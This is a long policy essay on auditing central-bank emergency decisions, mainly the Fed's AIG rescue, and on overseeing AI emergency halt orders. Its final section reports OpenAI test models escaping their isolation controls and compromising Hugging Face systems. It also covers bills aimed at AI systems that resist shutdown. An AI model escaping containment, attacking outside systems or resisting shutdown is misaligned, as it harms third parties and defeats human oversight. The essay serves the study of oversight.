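The events of 2025 and 2026 show that oversight can be used to pressure the Fed. The Fed's headquarters renovation was badly managed, and the president's allies used this against a Fed chair who would not cut rates. Because a true complaint can also be a pretext, Congress would not adequately protect the Fed's independence just by ensuring that GAO examines only real problems.

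The events also show that the Fed can be pressured without a GAO audit. The threats against Powell and Cook came from prosecutors and from the president's claim that he could dismiss them, and GAO can neither prosecute nor dismiss anyone. The monetary policy exclusion didn't protect either of them because it doesn't cover building contracts, which GAO could already audit, or a governor's mortgages. A president who wants lower rates can apply pressure over matters like these, which fall outside the exclusion.

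It is unclear whether the pressure changed monetary policy. The FOMC raised rates in September 2026, four months after Warsh took over, so the president had not got the rates he wanted by then. But the FOMC might have set rates differently if nobody had threatened its members.

A wider audit could still make such threats easier. A president needs cause to remove a governor, and a document that criticizes the governor could help him argue that he has it. If GAO reported that a governor had voted against a rate cut without considering the staff's latest forecast, the White House could call that neglect of duty, even if GAO meant it as advice about preparing for meetings. The governor would probably be entitled to notice and a chance to respond, as Cook was, but the dispute would be about a vote on interest rates instead of a mortgage.

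An audit can also protect the person under attack. Horowitz had access to the Board's records and interviewed governors, staff and contractors. His conclusion that he found no crime is more credible because he was so critical of the management. Without his review, the public would have had only the accusations and Powell's denials. Horowitz could judge the project against contract terms and ordinary standards of construction management, but GAO would have no equally firm criteria for judging an interest rate. Its report would be vaguer, and so easier for both sides to use selectively.

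On this evidence, the Fed has a fairly strong case against the current bills, which allow a review at any time and do not protect unreleased transcripts. Its case is much weaker against an audit held on a fixed schedule, years after the decisions it reviews. Such an audit would pose much less of a threat to current decisions, though officials might still worry about their reputations.

### Who protects the auditor?

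The Fed's concern would be greater if politicians could tell GAO what to conclude, but the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is better protected from political pressure than most officials. A commission made up mostly of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president, who may ask for more. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, one year longer than a Fed governor's, and so doesn't have to please a president or committee chair to be reappointed.

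The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General. Congress can do so by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for reasons listed in the law, such as neglect of duty or inefficiency. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, still matters legally. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law that let the Comptroller General decide on spending cuts. It reasoned that an officer whom Congress can remove answers to Congress and therefore cannot carry out the laws. The decision helps both sides of the argument over auditing monetary policy. Supporters can point out that GAO could not lawfully take over setting interest rates. Opponents can point out that the Court regarded GAO's head as an agent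 of Congress, from which the Fed is supposed to be independent.

Congress also controls GAO's budget because GAO, unlike the Fed, needs a new appropriation every year. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting that budget from about $812 million to $415 million while GAO was investigating whether the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld funds. Congress did not adopt the cut, but GAO's staff almost certainly noticed the warning.

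Orice Williams Brown, one of the officials responsible for GAO's 2011 audit of the Fed, became acting head of GAO when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. The law let Dodaro choose his temporary replacement, so the president could not install his own choice while the post was vacant. An acting head can run a difficult audit. Dodaro was acting head when Congress ordered the audit of the emergency programs in July 2010.

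If one party held the White House and Congress, it could choose a sympathetic permanent successor as Comptroller General, and its committee chairs could then request reviews of rate increases the president disliked. The 15-year term would protect a Comptroller General who wanted to resist, but it would also keep a partisan one in office long after that party lost power.

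## Reviewing an emergency judgment without hindsight

GAO's 2011 audit of the emergency programs did not assess whether the Fed had made the right decisions, but some other reviews did. Two of them examined the same part of the AIG rescue, in which the New York Fed paid large banks full value to cancel their contracts with AIG.

### The special inspector general's report on AIG

AIG had sold banks credit default swaps, which work much like insurance, to protect them against losses on bundles of debt called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). These banks were AIG's counterparties. When a CDO lost value or AIG's credit rating fell, AIG had to give the bank cash as collateral. By early November 2008, AIG had drawn about $61 billion of its $85 billion credit line, much of it to provide this collateral.

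The New York Fed stopped the drain by creating a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the CDOs at market value. Sixteen banks received $27.1 billion from the company, kept $35 billion of AIG's collateral, and canceled the swaps in return. The cash and collateral totaled $62.1 billion, roughly the CDOs' face value.

Representative Elijah Cummings and 26 other members of Congress asked Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, why the banks had received so much. His office, SIGTARP, answered in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (2009). *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (2010) summarized the findings for a House committee. New York Fed staff had telephoned eight of the largest counterparties over two days to ask for a discount. The Swiss bank UBS was willing to give up 2 percent if the others did the same, but they refused.

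Barofsky accepted that the New York Fed had valid concerns, but concluded that its policy choices had left it with a weak negotiating strategy. Because it insisted on treating all the banks equally, any large bank could veto a discount for everyone. It also refused to use its power as regulator of several of the banks. Only weeks earlier, the Treasury and the Fed had pressed nine large institutions hard to accept $125 billion in government investment. Barofsky said it was impossible to determine whether similar pressure on AIG's counterparties would have saved money.

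The Fed defended itself the same day, as Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue* reported. The New York Fed said in its written response, quoted in *Sigtarp report criticises New York Fed*, that it would have been inappropriate to use its supervisory authority to win discounts.

The New York Fed's general counsel gave a fuller reply in January, in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (Baxter, 2010). He said that AIG had to announce a $25 billion quarterly loss on November 10, and that the rating agencies had warned they would downgrade it unless it announced a solution at the same time. He argued that nobody would have believed a threat to let AIG fail two months after the Fed had rescued it. Most of the banks, he added, had little reason to accept less than face value because they already held collateral and CDOs worth at least that much.

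### GAO's review of the same rescue

In a letter dated January 19, 2010, the Federal Reserve (2010) said it would welcome a full GAO review of its actions on AIG. GAO had had the power to review aid to single firms since 2009, and it carried out the AIG review from March 2010 to September 2011 at the request of members of Congress.

For GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), staff read emails, proposals and advisers' forecasts, and interviewed Fed officials, AIG executives and 14 of the 16 banks. They reconstructed two alternatives to the structure the New York Fed chose. In one, the banks would have lent Maiden Lane III part of the money and absorbed losses before the New York Fed did. An adviser thought the negotiations could take a year or longer, and the New York Fed rejected the idea without asking the banks. In the other, the banks would have kept their CDOs and a new company would have taken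 over AIG's side of the swaps. New York Fed officials did not think they had the legal authority to do this.

New York Fed officials and the banks gave GAO different accounts of the discount talks. The officials said they had made the same request to all eight banks and given them until the close of business on Friday, November 7, to make an offer. The banks' accounts suggested that the New York Fed had asked only five, one of them only briefly. One bank was still considering possible discounts when the New York Fed withdrew its request. Another said it had agreed to a 2 percent discount but then heard that the New York Fed had decided against discounts.

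Two banks told GAO that the New York Fed had implied they might lose access to future crisis aid or the discount window if they refused. Officials disputed this. If the banks were right, somebody at the New York Fed had done what Baxter called "an abuse of our authority". GAO reported both accounts without deciding which was correct.

GAO's figures also cast some doubt on Baxter's claim that most of the banks were already safe. On October 24, only four of the 14 banks in GAO's comparison held enough collateral to cover the full fall in their CDOs' value. A fifth bank was just short, and two held less than half of what they needed. But AIG handed over more collateral before the talks, and the two banks with the largest holdings were almost fully covered, so Baxter's claim fits those two better than the others.

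GAO's findings contradicted Barofsky's on one point. He had reported that the New York Fed essentially copied the terms of its first loan to AIG from an abandoned private plan. GAO found that the Fed's interest rate was two percentage points higher and that the Fed also charged 8.5 percent on money AIG did not borrow. If AIG left $20 billion of the credit line unused for a year, that charge would be $1.7 billion. The private plan had a higher upfront fee, but GAO considered the Fed's terms more onerous overall. Officials could explain the higher rate but not the charge on unused money.

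GAO had more evidence than Barofsky but gave a milder verdict. It made no new recommendations and did not say whether the New York Fed should have kept negotiating. It did suggest that in a future crisis the Fed look for private solutions sooner and collect the information it needs in advance. The Board generally agreed with the findings.

### GAO's reviews of systemic-risk decisions

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with it, even if depositors above the insurance limit lose money. The Treasury Secretary can waive this rule if following it would seriously harm financial stability. The secretary must consult the president and have a recommendation from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Fed's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

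The Federal Deposit Insurance Act then requires GAO to go well beyond checking controls and report on the basis for the decision, its purpose, and its likely effect on the behavior of banks and uninsured depositors.

GAO's first such review, published in April 2010, covered the 2008 decisions on Wachovia, Citigroup and a program that guaranteed new bank debt and some deposits across the industry. The agencies argued that the law let them help banks that had not failed. GAO found some support for their reading but considered the law unclear and suggested that Congress clarify it. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act limited the exception to banks the FDIC has already taken over.

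The Treasury used the exception again in March 2023 to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. GAO's preliminary report that spring set out the basis for the decision, and GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) examined its likely effects. GAO analyzed several financial and economic indicators and concluded that the decision had likely prevented further instability (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

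Campbell's American Banker article, *GAO*, described the agencies as "justified" and noted GAO's warning that their actions could weaken market discipline. "Justified" is a stronger claim than "likely prevented further instability", because a measure can work and still be unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service points out that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own. Indicators can show that markets calmed, but not what would have happened if uninsured depositors had lost money. The FDIC put the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from 110 banks. Congress has since widened the scope of these GAO reviews.

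### The Bank of England's review and the limits on foreign auditors

In the autumn of 2008, the Bank of England lent secretly to two large British banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland, and disclosed the loans a year later. In May 2012, the Bank's governing body, the Court, asked Ian Plenderleith to review them. He had spent more than three decades at the Bank and sat on its interest-rate committee.

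The Bank of England commissioned Plenderleith's (2012) *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* to draw lessons for future lending to individual institutions. The terms of reference left out a wider review of what all the British authorities had done together, which the Bank's Court thought an independent body would have to conduct. Plenderleith could therefore examine the Bank's actions but not whether the Treasury or the banking regulator should have stepped in sooner.

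Plenderleith concluded that the lending had achieved its purpose and recommended better preparation for the next crisis. By the time he reported, the government had made about £175 million from the loans to the two banks, and HBOS had repaid everything by January 16, 2009, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. The Court discussed the report with him on October 26, 2012, and published it in full. The Court's chairman welcomed it along with two other reviews (Bank of England (2012)).

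In 2012, Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, had no general power to examine the Bank of England's value for money. A 2016 law allows it to examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which the Bank uses its resources, but it may not question "the merits" of the Bank's policy objectives.

The European Central Bank's statute limits the European Court of Auditors to examining "the operational efficiency of the management" of the bank. Even under this narrow mandate, the auditors complained in a 2018 report on the bank's handling of failing lenders that it had withheld some of the documents they needed.

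### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

At the January 2010 hearing on AIG, Representative Paul Kanjorski described a football game he had just watched, according to the House transcript. A quarterback had thrown an interception near the end, and his team lost. Kanjorski joked that he had held several meetings about it, and that everyone there "would have made the correct decision after the fact".

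The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. Other groups were told that a different outcome had occurred, and each group tended to rate the outcome it was given as more likely. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still could not ignore it.

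Later studies generally confirm this. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a small to medium average effect, and a direct replication of Fischhoff's work succeeded in 2021.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the odds are known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one experiment, 20 students judged medical decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a man with heart disease when 8 percent of such patients die from the operation. The students rated the same decision more highly if the patient lived. In 2023, researchers repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, which appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

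Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) is closer to an official review. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge. They told another group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Both groups were given the same evidence and the same rule, that the precaution was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Only 24 percent of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57 percent of the second found the city negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to resist it, but 56 percent still found negligence.

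In 1999, Reid Hastie and colleagues found a similar gap among jury-eligible adults who considered a train accident. But in a 2011 study by Rachlinski and two colleagues, knowing what a police search had found made little difference to judges' decisions about whether the police had good enough grounds for it. The detailed law on searches may have helped. If so, firm criteria could protect a review from hindsight better than a warning about bias.

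Outcome bias can also favor the people under review. Baxter defended Maiden Lane III partly by noting that it had already repaid more than $6 billion of the New York Fed's loan. In January 2010, the Treasury expected to lose more than $30 billion on its own investment in AIG. By the end of 2012, it reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion for itself and the Fed. Anyone judging the 2008 decisions by their results would have had to change their mind within those three years.

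### A procedure for reviewing judgment

None of these reviewers used a full method for keeping the outcome out of the verdict. Their experience and the experiments suggest one with five steps:

1. **Freeze the record.** Collect the emails, forecasts and memos that existed when officials decided, preferably within weeks, and keep later evidence in a separate file. After Barofsky had published his report, documents came to light that his auditors had never received.
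2. **List the options then open.** Include doing nothing and waiting a day, with the arguments officials knew at the time. GAO did much of this for Maiden Lane III.
3. **Hide the outcome from some reviewers.** Give a second group the frozen file, with names and dates changed if the case is famous. If that group finds the choice reasonable and the informed group does not, hindsight may be the reason.
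4. **Ask whether the choice lay within a reasonable range.** The test is whether a competent official with this file could have chosen it, which is easier to pass than whether the reviewer would have.
5. **Report disagreement separately from breach.** A breach means that somebody broke a law, exceeded their authority or ignored a written rule. A reviewer who would simply have chosen differently should say so under another heading.

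The third step has a drawback, because outcomes are sometimes good evidence. If a central bank expected small losses on ten facilities and took large losses on eight of them, its forecasting was probably poor. A single outcome is much weaker evidence, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

### Applying it to November 7, 2008

On the evening of Friday, November 7, New York Fed staff recommended ending the search for discounts. Geithner, then the bank's president, and the Board's vice chairman both agreed. Was that decision reasonable?

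A record frozen at the time of the decision would include UBS's conditional offer, AIG's failed attempts to negotiate, the rating agencies' warning, and an adviser's estimates of possible discounts, which ranged from $1.1 billion to $6.4 billion. It would leave out Maiden Lane III's later profits.

New York Fed officials understood French regulators to say that French law prohibited French banks from accepting a discount. After Barofsky's report, the regulators told him that they had not "slam[med] the door" on further talks. Reviewers shouldn't assume that the New York Fed knew this in 2008, but they can ask why it relied on what it had heard instead of doing its own legal analysis.

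The main options that evening were these:

| Option | Possible gain | Main objection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and pay full value | Contracts ready by Monday | No discount |
| Ask every bank to match UBS's 2 percent | About $1.3 billion | One refusal could end the talks |
| Have Geithner and Bernanke press the banks together | Up to $6.4 billion, the adviser's highest estimate | Regulators would be using their power to win a commercial deal |
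| Negotiate separately with each bank | Unknown | Unequal treatment and too little time |
| Threaten to let AIG fail | Unknown | Not credible, and might cause a downgrade |

The outcome would be hard to hide, because by 2011 almost every American finance expert knew that AIG had survived. Reviewers could give a disguised file to bankruptcy lawyers in another country, though some would probably recognize the case.

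A rough calculation helps with the reasonable range. It was worth continuing if:

*chance of a discount × size of the discount > added risk of missing the deadline × cost of missing it*

Suppose another round of calls had a one in four chance of winning the $1.3 billion discount, and missing Monday's deadline would have cost $50 billion. The expected gain was $325 million, so the round was worth trying only if it added less than 0.65 percentage points to the risk of missing the deadline. For a $6.4 billion discount, the limit rises to 3.2 points. Officials did not have such exact numbers, and the $50 billion is only an assumption. But stopping would look unreasonable only if the cost were far lower or the chance of a discount far higher. The New York Fed also needed the weekend to settle contract details with the eight banks.

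So the decision to stop on Friday was within a reasonable range, but waiting until Wednesday to start asking is harder to defend. The New York Fed had hired advisers in September and October, and AIG had been failing for weeks to get concessions from the same banks. Reviewers should judge when to start as a separate decision, with its own record and options, because otherwise officials could delay and then cite the lack of time as an excuse.

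The decision to pay full value involved no clear breach. Barofsky reported that the Board and the New York Fed's directors both approved it, and Board officials told GAO that they had expected discounts but had not required them. A reviewer who would have made one more round of calls should report that as a disagreement rather than a breach. The alleged threats to two banks, however, would have violated the New York Fed's stated principles if they happened. A reviewer with access to call notes and the power to question people under oath might find out whether they did.

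### Can a well-documented bad decision pass?

A reviewer who checks only the process can approve a terrible decision. If the New York Fed had listed every option in an excellent memo on November 7 and obtained every signature, but had then offered the banks 10 percent more than face value to make sure they accepted, the controls would have worked perfectly and taxpayers would have taken on more than $6 billion of needless cost. Officials who expect this kind of review also have a reason to spend time on memos that protect them.

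The opposite mistake is possible too. The Board's poorly documented loans to four dealers' affiliates may still have been a good idea.

The 10 percent premium fails the reasonable-range test, because no competent official would have offered it when the banks were already willing to accept face value. Many bad decisions will still pass, since a wide range of choices can look reasonable in a panic, but a test strict enough to rule them out would also punish officials for bad luck. A reviewer can partly make up for this leniency by publishing disagreements, which let the public see that a permitted choice was a poor one.

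### Who should judge the substance?

Auditors are good at establishing what happened. GAO got 14 of the banks to describe conversations that the New York Fed remembered differently, and it noticed loan terms that Barofsky had missed. But GAO has little experience negotiating with banks during a crisis, and it was reluctant to pass judgment. Barofsky was less reluctant, but his strongest criticism rested partly on a comparison with the nine institutions that had accepted government investment. The same pressure might not have worked on AIG's counterparties, because they would have been giving up money, while the nine institutions were receiving capital.

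Experts can judge whether a choice was reasonable, but most people who know emergency lending well have worked for a central bank or for banks that might need its help, so they may not be impartial. Plenderleith's review is open to this objection, and the Bank's own governing body chose him. For the bailout, Congress instead had the leaders of both parties appoint a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel's June 2010 report on AIG concluded that the government had not exhausted its options before committing $85 billion, a much firmer verdict than GAO's. But the panel knew by then how the first loan had turned out and that AIG had needed far more money.

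Legislators are the least suited to reconstructing a decision. At the January 2010 hearing, each member had five minutes. The presiding member cut off Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, while he was asking whether Geithner had known of a staff report that favored letting AIG go bankrupt. Some members had also voted on the financial rescue, so they had their own records to defend.

Congress is better placed than auditors to settle disagreements about values. New York Fed officials called equal treatment of the banks a "core value", while Barofsky objected that some of them had received billions in American aid and others had not. An audit cannot determine whether equal treatment is worth losing a discount, but Congress can write a rule for the next emergency.

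The best arrangement would probably divide the work between an auditor and a small panel. The auditor would assemble the record and report any breaches. The panel would then decide whether the central bank's decision was reasonable and publish any dissents. Someone other than the central bank would choose the panel's members, who would include people who have never worked for a central bank.

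## Auditing an AI overseer's emergency orders

An AI overseer is a public body that can order an advanced AI system urgently halted or restricted. Like the Federal Reserve Board in 2008, it would have to act quickly, on incomplete evidence, in ways that help or hurt a few very large companies. In 2026, members of Congress and the governor of California proposed giving officials such powers. Their proposals include detailed duties for AI companies but few for the officials who would issue the orders.

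### Who can restrict an AI model now

The European Commission comes closest to being an AI overseer. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider, so this power is better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an overnight emergency. The European Court of Auditors can audit the Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines.

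The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order only requests this access and gives nobody the power to halt a model.

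The administration can still restrict a developer through other laws. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes export controls that the administration placed on a leading AI company in 2026 with little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the administration would probably do this again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato objects that the executive branch does not have to publish its reasoning. An auditor would have even less information than GAO had for the loans to the four dealers' affiliates, because the Board at least had a legal duty to report its justification.

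### Proposals for emergency powers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). These incidents include an AI system unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interfering with a shutdown instruction, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

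The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

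The bill provides for an audit only of the company, to verify that it obeyed the orders. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order and the determination behind it, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no limit on how long an order may last. It also doesn't require the department to preserve its own notes and forecasts, although general federal records law would apply to them.

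GAO can already audit the Department of Homeland Security, and no law bars it from auditing AI decisions the way section 714(b) bars it from auditing monetary policy. But GAO cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under the bill, the secretary would consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, so some of the evidence could fall into that category.

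California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for a similar state power on November 18, 2026. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists the four outside experts who advised his administration on them. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The state legislature would still have to create this power.

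After each order, California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and draw lessons. This is closer to a review of the overseer than anything in the federal bill, but the office is part of the governor's administration and advised on the recommendations. It would be in much the same position as the Board division that reviewed the Fed's pandemic facilities. The California State Auditor would be a better choice because the auditor is independent of the governor and takes requests from a legislative committee.

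A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is only an outline. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy described it on November 19, and it would include authority to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The article, written for risk managers, objects that neither this phrase nor California's term "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough.

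Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* recommends requiring governors to have objective, verifiable findings before they act, and limiting the scope and duration of their powers. It cites Pennsylvania, where voters in 2021 capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato's aim is to prevent abuse, but such limits would also give an auditor firm criteria, such as whether an order lasted more than 21 days without an extension.

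### Audits of the developers

The audit duties that governments have created so far apply to AI companies. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the people who check AI models. One sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois's SB 315 puts its audit duty on developers, as does the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September, which provides for outside auditors.

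These audits would matter to a review of an overseer because the overseer would probably rely on their results when deciding whether to halt a model. GAO similarly depended on Deloitte's testing of the Fed's accounts in 2011. If an AI auditor had been too lenient with a developer, the overseer might miss a danger even though its own records would look complete.

Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. One remedy in the California recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, is for state officials to assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting the companies hire them. This would reduce the pressure from companies, but if the AI overseer made the assignments, auditors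 would depend on it for work and might hesitate to contradict it.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. METR reviewed a company rather than a public overseer, but its review is a useful example of what outsiders can find out soon after an AI emergency.

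Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. By comparison, GAO's 2011 audit took about 11 months. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000.

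OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the review. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the models' behavior, and it also set the dates the review would cover. Most of the questions were factual, such as which models were involved and what instructions they had received. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent another incident, so they could establish much of what had happened but not whether OpenAI had handled it well.

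METR had published a list of what such an investigator needs, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares that list with the access METR got.

| What METR says an investigator needs | What it had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models; OpenAI had deactivated the main one |
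| Complete records of what the models did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how training had led to the behavior was outside the scope |

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this set might be incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger one. They tested whether it was complete by randomly sampling 100 messages from a separate log and looking for the source of each in the transcripts. They concluded that they had the transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor of an emergency order could likewise sample the overseer's phone logs and check whether the official file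 accounts for each call.

The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they used one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out, and they caught it making ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data. If an overseer halts a company's model, the overseer's auditor should probably not rely on that company's other models to analyze the evidence.

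OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published review, but METR could say whether the cuts had affected anything important. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the review's conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text, one of which concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. This arrangement is sensible because the public at least learns that something is missing. However, METR admitted that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

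A commenter on the version of the review posted on the internet forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. METR deserves credit for listing the review's limits so fully. But an investigator who needs an invitation can't set the scope of the investigation, and an overseer that had made a bad decision would have little reason to invite one.

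### A hypothetical 14-day halt

The following order is invented, as are the overseer and the law behind it. The law lets a federal overseer with "credible evidence of imminent mass harm" halt a model for up to 14 days. The overseer must put its reasons in writing within 24 hours and treat models with similar test results alike.

On March 1, 2027, the overseer's staff test a new model from Company A. In 3 of 20 trials, it finds a way to shut down a simulated power grid. The staff estimate a 10 percent chance that someone will use the model in a successful attack within two weeks, and the agency's head signs a halt order that night. A similar model from Company B succeeded in 2 of 20 trials in January, but it stays online. One adviser at the meeting owns shares in Company B. Company A fixes the weakness, the order expires on March 15, and no attack has taken place.

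| Question | Who should answer it | What they would use |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence meet the legal trigger? | Auditor | The law and the file as it stood on March 1 |
| Did the overseer give written reasons in time? | Auditor | The signed order and its time stamp |
| Did it treat the two companies alike? | Auditor | Both sets of test results |
| Did the adviser have a conflict of interest? | Auditor | Financial disclosures and the list of those present |
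| Did staff run the tests properly? | Auditor | Test settings, logs and written procedures |
| Was the 10 percent estimate reasonable? | Expert panel | The frozen record, without later events |
| Is a 10 percent risk enough to justify a halt? | Legislators | The likely harm, the cost and public values |

The auditor would find it hard to judge whether the overseer treated the two companies equally. The difference between three successes and two in 20 trials could easily be chance. If the overseer had a written rule to halt any model that succeeded three times, it followed the rule, but the rule may need to require more trials. If it had no rule, the auditor should ask why it stopped only one company. There might be a good reason, such as Company B selling its model only to a few power companies. The auditor should also check whether staff tested both models under the same conditions, because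 a test with safety filters off can't fairly be compared with one with them on.

To audit the legal trigger, an auditor can check whether the file contained evidence of mass harm and whether anyone explained why the harm was imminent. But whether a 10 percent chance over two weeks counts as "imminent" depends partly on the estimate itself. The auditor could report that the overseer had addressed each part of the trigger and leave the panel to judge the strength of the estimate.

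The panel's members would need security clearances, which can take months, so the government should appoint them before an emergency. Each member could read the file as it stood on March 1 and write down an estimate before talking to the others. If five members gave 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 percent, the overseer's estimate of 10 percent would be reasonable. If they all gave less than 1 percent, the overseer would need to explain why its estimate was so much higher.

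Legislators would still have to decide how large a risk justifies a halt. In simplified form, a halt is worthwhile if:

*chance of disaster × share of the risk the halt removes × harm from the disaster > cost of the halt*

Suppose the halt cost Company A and its customers $20 million a day, or $280 million in all, and removed 80 percent of the risk. If the chance of an attack was 10 percent, the halt was worthwhile if the attack would have done more than $3.5 billion in damage. At a 1 percent chance, the damage would have to exceed $35 billion. The panel can help with the first two terms, but neither it nor an auditor has special authority to say how much lost business is acceptable to prevent one expected death.

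### Why "no harm followed" proves little

After March 15, Company A would probably point out that nothing had happened. Suppose the overseer halts a model whenever it estimates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and its estimates are well calibrated, so disaster would strike in about one in ten such cases if nobody acted. About nine of every ten halts would then be unneeded. If the cases are independent, the chance that five halts in a row are unneeded is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent.

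An alarmist overseer might report a 10 percent risk when the true risk was only 1 percent. All five of its halts would then be unneeded 95 percent of the time. But even proof that all five were unneeded would be only weak evidence that the overseer was alarmist, since a well-calibrated one would have the same record more than half the time. It would take 29 unneeded halts in a row before a well-calibrated overseer had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record.

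Nobody can directly count the unneeded halts, because no harm follows whether a halt prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. The quiet fortnight therefore can't help Company A show that the overseer overreacted, or help the overseer's supporters show that it saved lives.

In some cases, investigators can get better evidence about an AI overseer's emergency order than about the Fed's decision on AIG, since nobody can rerun September 2008 with a different decision. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a halted model, so investigators could later run it in isolation and find out what it could do. But this test would not show whether anyone had been planning to use the model for an attack, and, as METR found, the company may have made the model inaccessible.

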